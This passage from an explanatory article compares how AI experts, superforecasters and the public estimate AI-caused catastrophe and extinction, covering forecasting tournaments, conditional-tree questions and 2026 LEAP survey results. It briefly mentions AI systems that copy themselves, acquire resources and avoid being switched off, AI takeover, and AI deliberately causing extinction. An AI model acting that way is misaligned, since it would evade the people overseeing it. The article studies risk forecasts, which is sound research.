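| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Everyone used the same definitions, so different ideas of what "catastrophe" means can't explain these gaps. The ratio between the groups' estimates is largest for the most extreme outcome and the nearest date, while the difference in percentage points is smallest there. By 2100, the difference is 2.6 points for extinction and 9.9 for catastrophe, so whether the groups are closer on extinction depends on whether one compares ratios or differences.

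The institute gave participants good reasons to take the debate seriously. They worked in teams, wrote out their arguments and could win prizes for good ones. For dates after 2030, they also scored higher if they correctly predicted other participants' forecasts. Even so, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

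Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will check their accuracy for decades. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. These forecasts are weak evidence, because anyone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away would reasonably give low numbers for 2030 and high ones for 2100. The overestimates are stronger evidence, since they suggest that these participants misjudged the people they were trying to persuade.

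Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to be less worried. The five AI experts in the top fifth gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.24%, below even the superforecasters' 0.38%. But five people is a small sample, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They may have scored well because they knew their friends' opinions.

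After the tournament, the institute asked participants about extinction again, this time assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. The new questions didn't define extinction as carefully, so the comparison is rough. These are the medians for the people who took part in the follow-up:

| Extinction caused by AI | 78 superforecasters | 21–23 experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
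| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2 |

Part of the disagreement was therefore about when AGI would arrive and how quickly disaster might follow. A question that assumes AGI and has a distant deadline removes much of this disagreement. ESPAI's five-category question assumes HLMI and is about "the long run", so it may make researchers look more united than a question about this century would.

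Both groups also gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters. A superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% can still think that preventing it deserves more money than preventing any other danger.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together two groups who disagreed even more strongly. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group were eleven AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put it above 10%.

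In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said that governments and the public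 were responding to AI better than they had expected.

The participants also answered questions about less extreme outcomes. One set of bad outcomes caused by AI included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned, median | Sceptical, median | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
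| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| Over 60% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 5 | 27 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Widening the outcome did most to shrink the ratio, which fell from 167 to 5 without any change of deadline. Yet the gap in percentage points grew from 20 to 27. It shrank only when the deadline moved from 2100 to 3023. The two groups expected bad outcomes at very different times:

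| When one of the bad outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(As with ESPAI, the medians in a column needn't add up to 100%.)

The sceptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about the period after 2100. They also expected AI to gain power more slowly. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never". But both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant areas.

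The two groups agree less than their totals of 40% and 30% suggest, because they had different disasters in mind. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, of a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI. These differences partly cancel out when one category combines both kinds of disaster.

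A thousand-year deadline may also bring forecasts closer together because nobody knows much about the year 3000. Forecasters with little information may choose middling numbers, much as respondents tend towards an even split between categories. Some disagreement also remained, as at least three quarters of the concerned group thought humanity less likely to escape all the bad outcomes than the median sceptic did.

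The study can't show how much AI experts in general disagree, because the organisers picked the participants for their opposing views. It does show that answers from the same 22 people can produce a headline about deep division or one about broad agreement. For a government planning the next few decades, the answers for 2100 are more useful than those for 3023. But some sceptics thought that even their own low numbers called for action. One thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high", so policymakers should respond to them in the same way.

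### Nearer questions that would change people's minds

When people disagree about 2100, it might help to find an event by 2030 that would change their forecasts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find such events. An interviewer first asked an expert for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, using the tournament's threshold of 5,000 people. The expert then named an event, often by 2030, that would make extinction seem much more likely, and gave a new probability assuming it happened. The two repeated this for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. This produced a tree of events, with extinction or survival at the end of each branch.

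The institute used 24 such interviews to write 75 questions with exact resolution criteria. Superforecasters and concerned experts then answered a small selection more carefully, estimating how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The institute used these estimates to score each question's "value of information", meaning how much knowing the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty about extinction. The score runs from 0% (no reduction) to 100% (no uncertainty left).

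One question, on "administrative disempowerment", is whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives by 2030. It would resolve as yes if, for example, AI systems in some country froze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Its average score was 3.55% among eight superforecasters and 1.26% among five experts, each group's highest for any 2030 question.

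A single superforecaster produced most of that 3.55%. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The event therefore accounted for

0.005 × 10% = 0.05%,

or half of this person's total worry about extinction, and the question scored 25%. The other seven must have averaged only about 0.5%.

Another question was whether the world would still have no "aligned" AGI by 2070, meaning a highly capable system that also passes safety tests and has experts' confidence. It scored 14.71% among six experts and 0.37% among eight superforecasters. Although the criteria were exact, a "yes" would make the experts more worried on average and the superforecasters less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

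The 2023 study found the same difficulty with economic growth. Ten participants said an existential catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, eight said it would be less likely, and four said such growth would make no difference. Some saw the growth as proof that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a warning of how powerful AI had become.

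Even well-chosen questions would do little to reduce disagreement. One of the best in the 2023 study was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should reduce the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of that reduction would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates if evaluators did not find these abilities.

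Conditional trees still improve on the questions forecasting platforms usually ask. The superforecasters found the method's 2030 questions nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Because so few people answered, the scores for individual questions are very uncertain, and McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to rely on them too much.

### The 2026 forecasts of harms and benefits

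The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey also uses exact thresholds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its results on AI's risks, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

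Here the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, but in the 2022 tournament they were far less worried. Different people took part, but the lower threshold for harm is a likely reason for the change. Someone can be almost sure that AI will cause a deadly accident or a ruinous cyberattack and still doubt that it could kill hundreds of millions of people. If a survey asked only about small disasters, the superforecasters would appear more pessimistic than the experts.

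LEAP also used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked for separate forecasts under its slow and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. From 16 June to 7 July LEAP asked about benefits under the same scenarios, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers. These are the experts' medians from the two surveys:

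| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

For comparison, those three diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, and US life expectancy is now 79.

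When the experts assume rapid progress, they expect both more danger and more benefit. Their probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high, and they expect the average American to live ten years longer. Faster progress would presumably move probability from ESPAI's middle categories to both extremes, so an expert's average score might hardly change.

The shared threshold also allows a comparison with the tournament. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a catastrophe by 2100 a median probability of 12%, with no assumption about the speed of progress. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave 10% even when they assumed rapid progress. Wording probably doesn't explain the lower figure. It could reflect a fall in worry since 2022 or LEAP's broader group of experts, which includes economists and industry leaders.

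LEAP's experts still disagree when the questions are precise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. In ESPAI's vaguer extinction questions, disagreement accounted for about 40% of the variation. The two surveys cover very different subjects, so this comparison doesn't show that precision increases disagreement, but it also gives no sign that precision eliminates disagreement.

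### Just outside the threshold

An exact threshold can put two similar events in opposite categories. If AI killed 9% of humanity, more than 700 million people, LEAP and the tournament would both record that no catastrophe had occurred, because the death toll was below 10%. Some of LEAP's forecasters gave low answers because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before the toll could reach that level.

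Within days of the survey, another event nearly met a question's criteria. LEAP had asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling follows the criteria, but many people who wanted to know when governments would start restricting powerful AI would count the suspension.

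Organisations also set very different thresholds. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study with 272 experts, a "catastrophic" outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". Experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. The tournament's AI experts had put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.35%, but the tournament's definition required about 800 times as many deaths. The newer study's format may also have raised its figures. MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* shows that experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so an even split would put 20 points on catastrophic.

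### Bad futures in which nobody dies

Death tolls are easy to define, so they appeal to people who write resolution criteria. A permanent world dictatorship with a healthy population and a growing economy would not count as an existential catastrophe in the 2023 study, or as a catastrophe in the tournament. Neither would a peaceful takeover by AI systems. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, could include both. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%, but Hadshar warns that this figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's.

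This gap in the criteria affected at least one answer. A concerned participant in the 2023 study lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe partly because they now thought an AI "takeover" was more likely instead. The lower forecast made them look more optimistic and closer to the sceptics, but that part of the change only reflected a different view of which disaster to expect.

Some of the futures the sceptics favoured didn't fit the questions well either. A few sceptics thought that humans and AI would develop together and gradually merge. If that happened, it would be hard to say whether humanity had died out, even with a population count.

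Survey organisers can write exact questions about some harms that kill nobody. LEAP used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also be classed as authoritarian by 2040. But each such question covers only one kind of harm, which the organisers have to think of in advance. The "intangible impacts" in *Prioritizing risks from AI* cover many more kinds, but bring back the vagueness that thresholds were meant to remove.

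### Everything above the line

Exact thresholds for disaster also do not distinguish among the better futures. Two experts who both give extinction by 2100 a 3% chance might still disagree about whether AI will improve most people's lives.

LEAP's questions about benefits distinguish more finely among better futures, but the answers show how hard it is to pick a threshold for a good one. Experts expected rapid AI progress to bring large gains in health and wealth, yet forecasters expected almost no change in how people rate their lives from 0 to 10. The world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most groups' medians for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6. No group's median exceeded 6.1, however fast AI was assumed to advance.

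A world with 500,000 deaths from those three diseases instead of 2.5 million, but hardly any rise in life satisfaction, would surely meet a health-based threshold for "rapid growth in human flourishing" but would not meet one based on life satisfaction. Anyone defining "extremely good" exactly would have to choose between these measures or set a threshold for each. LEAP's questions cover each benefit separately, so its medians don't show how likely experts think it is that people will be healthy, rich, satisfied and free all at once.
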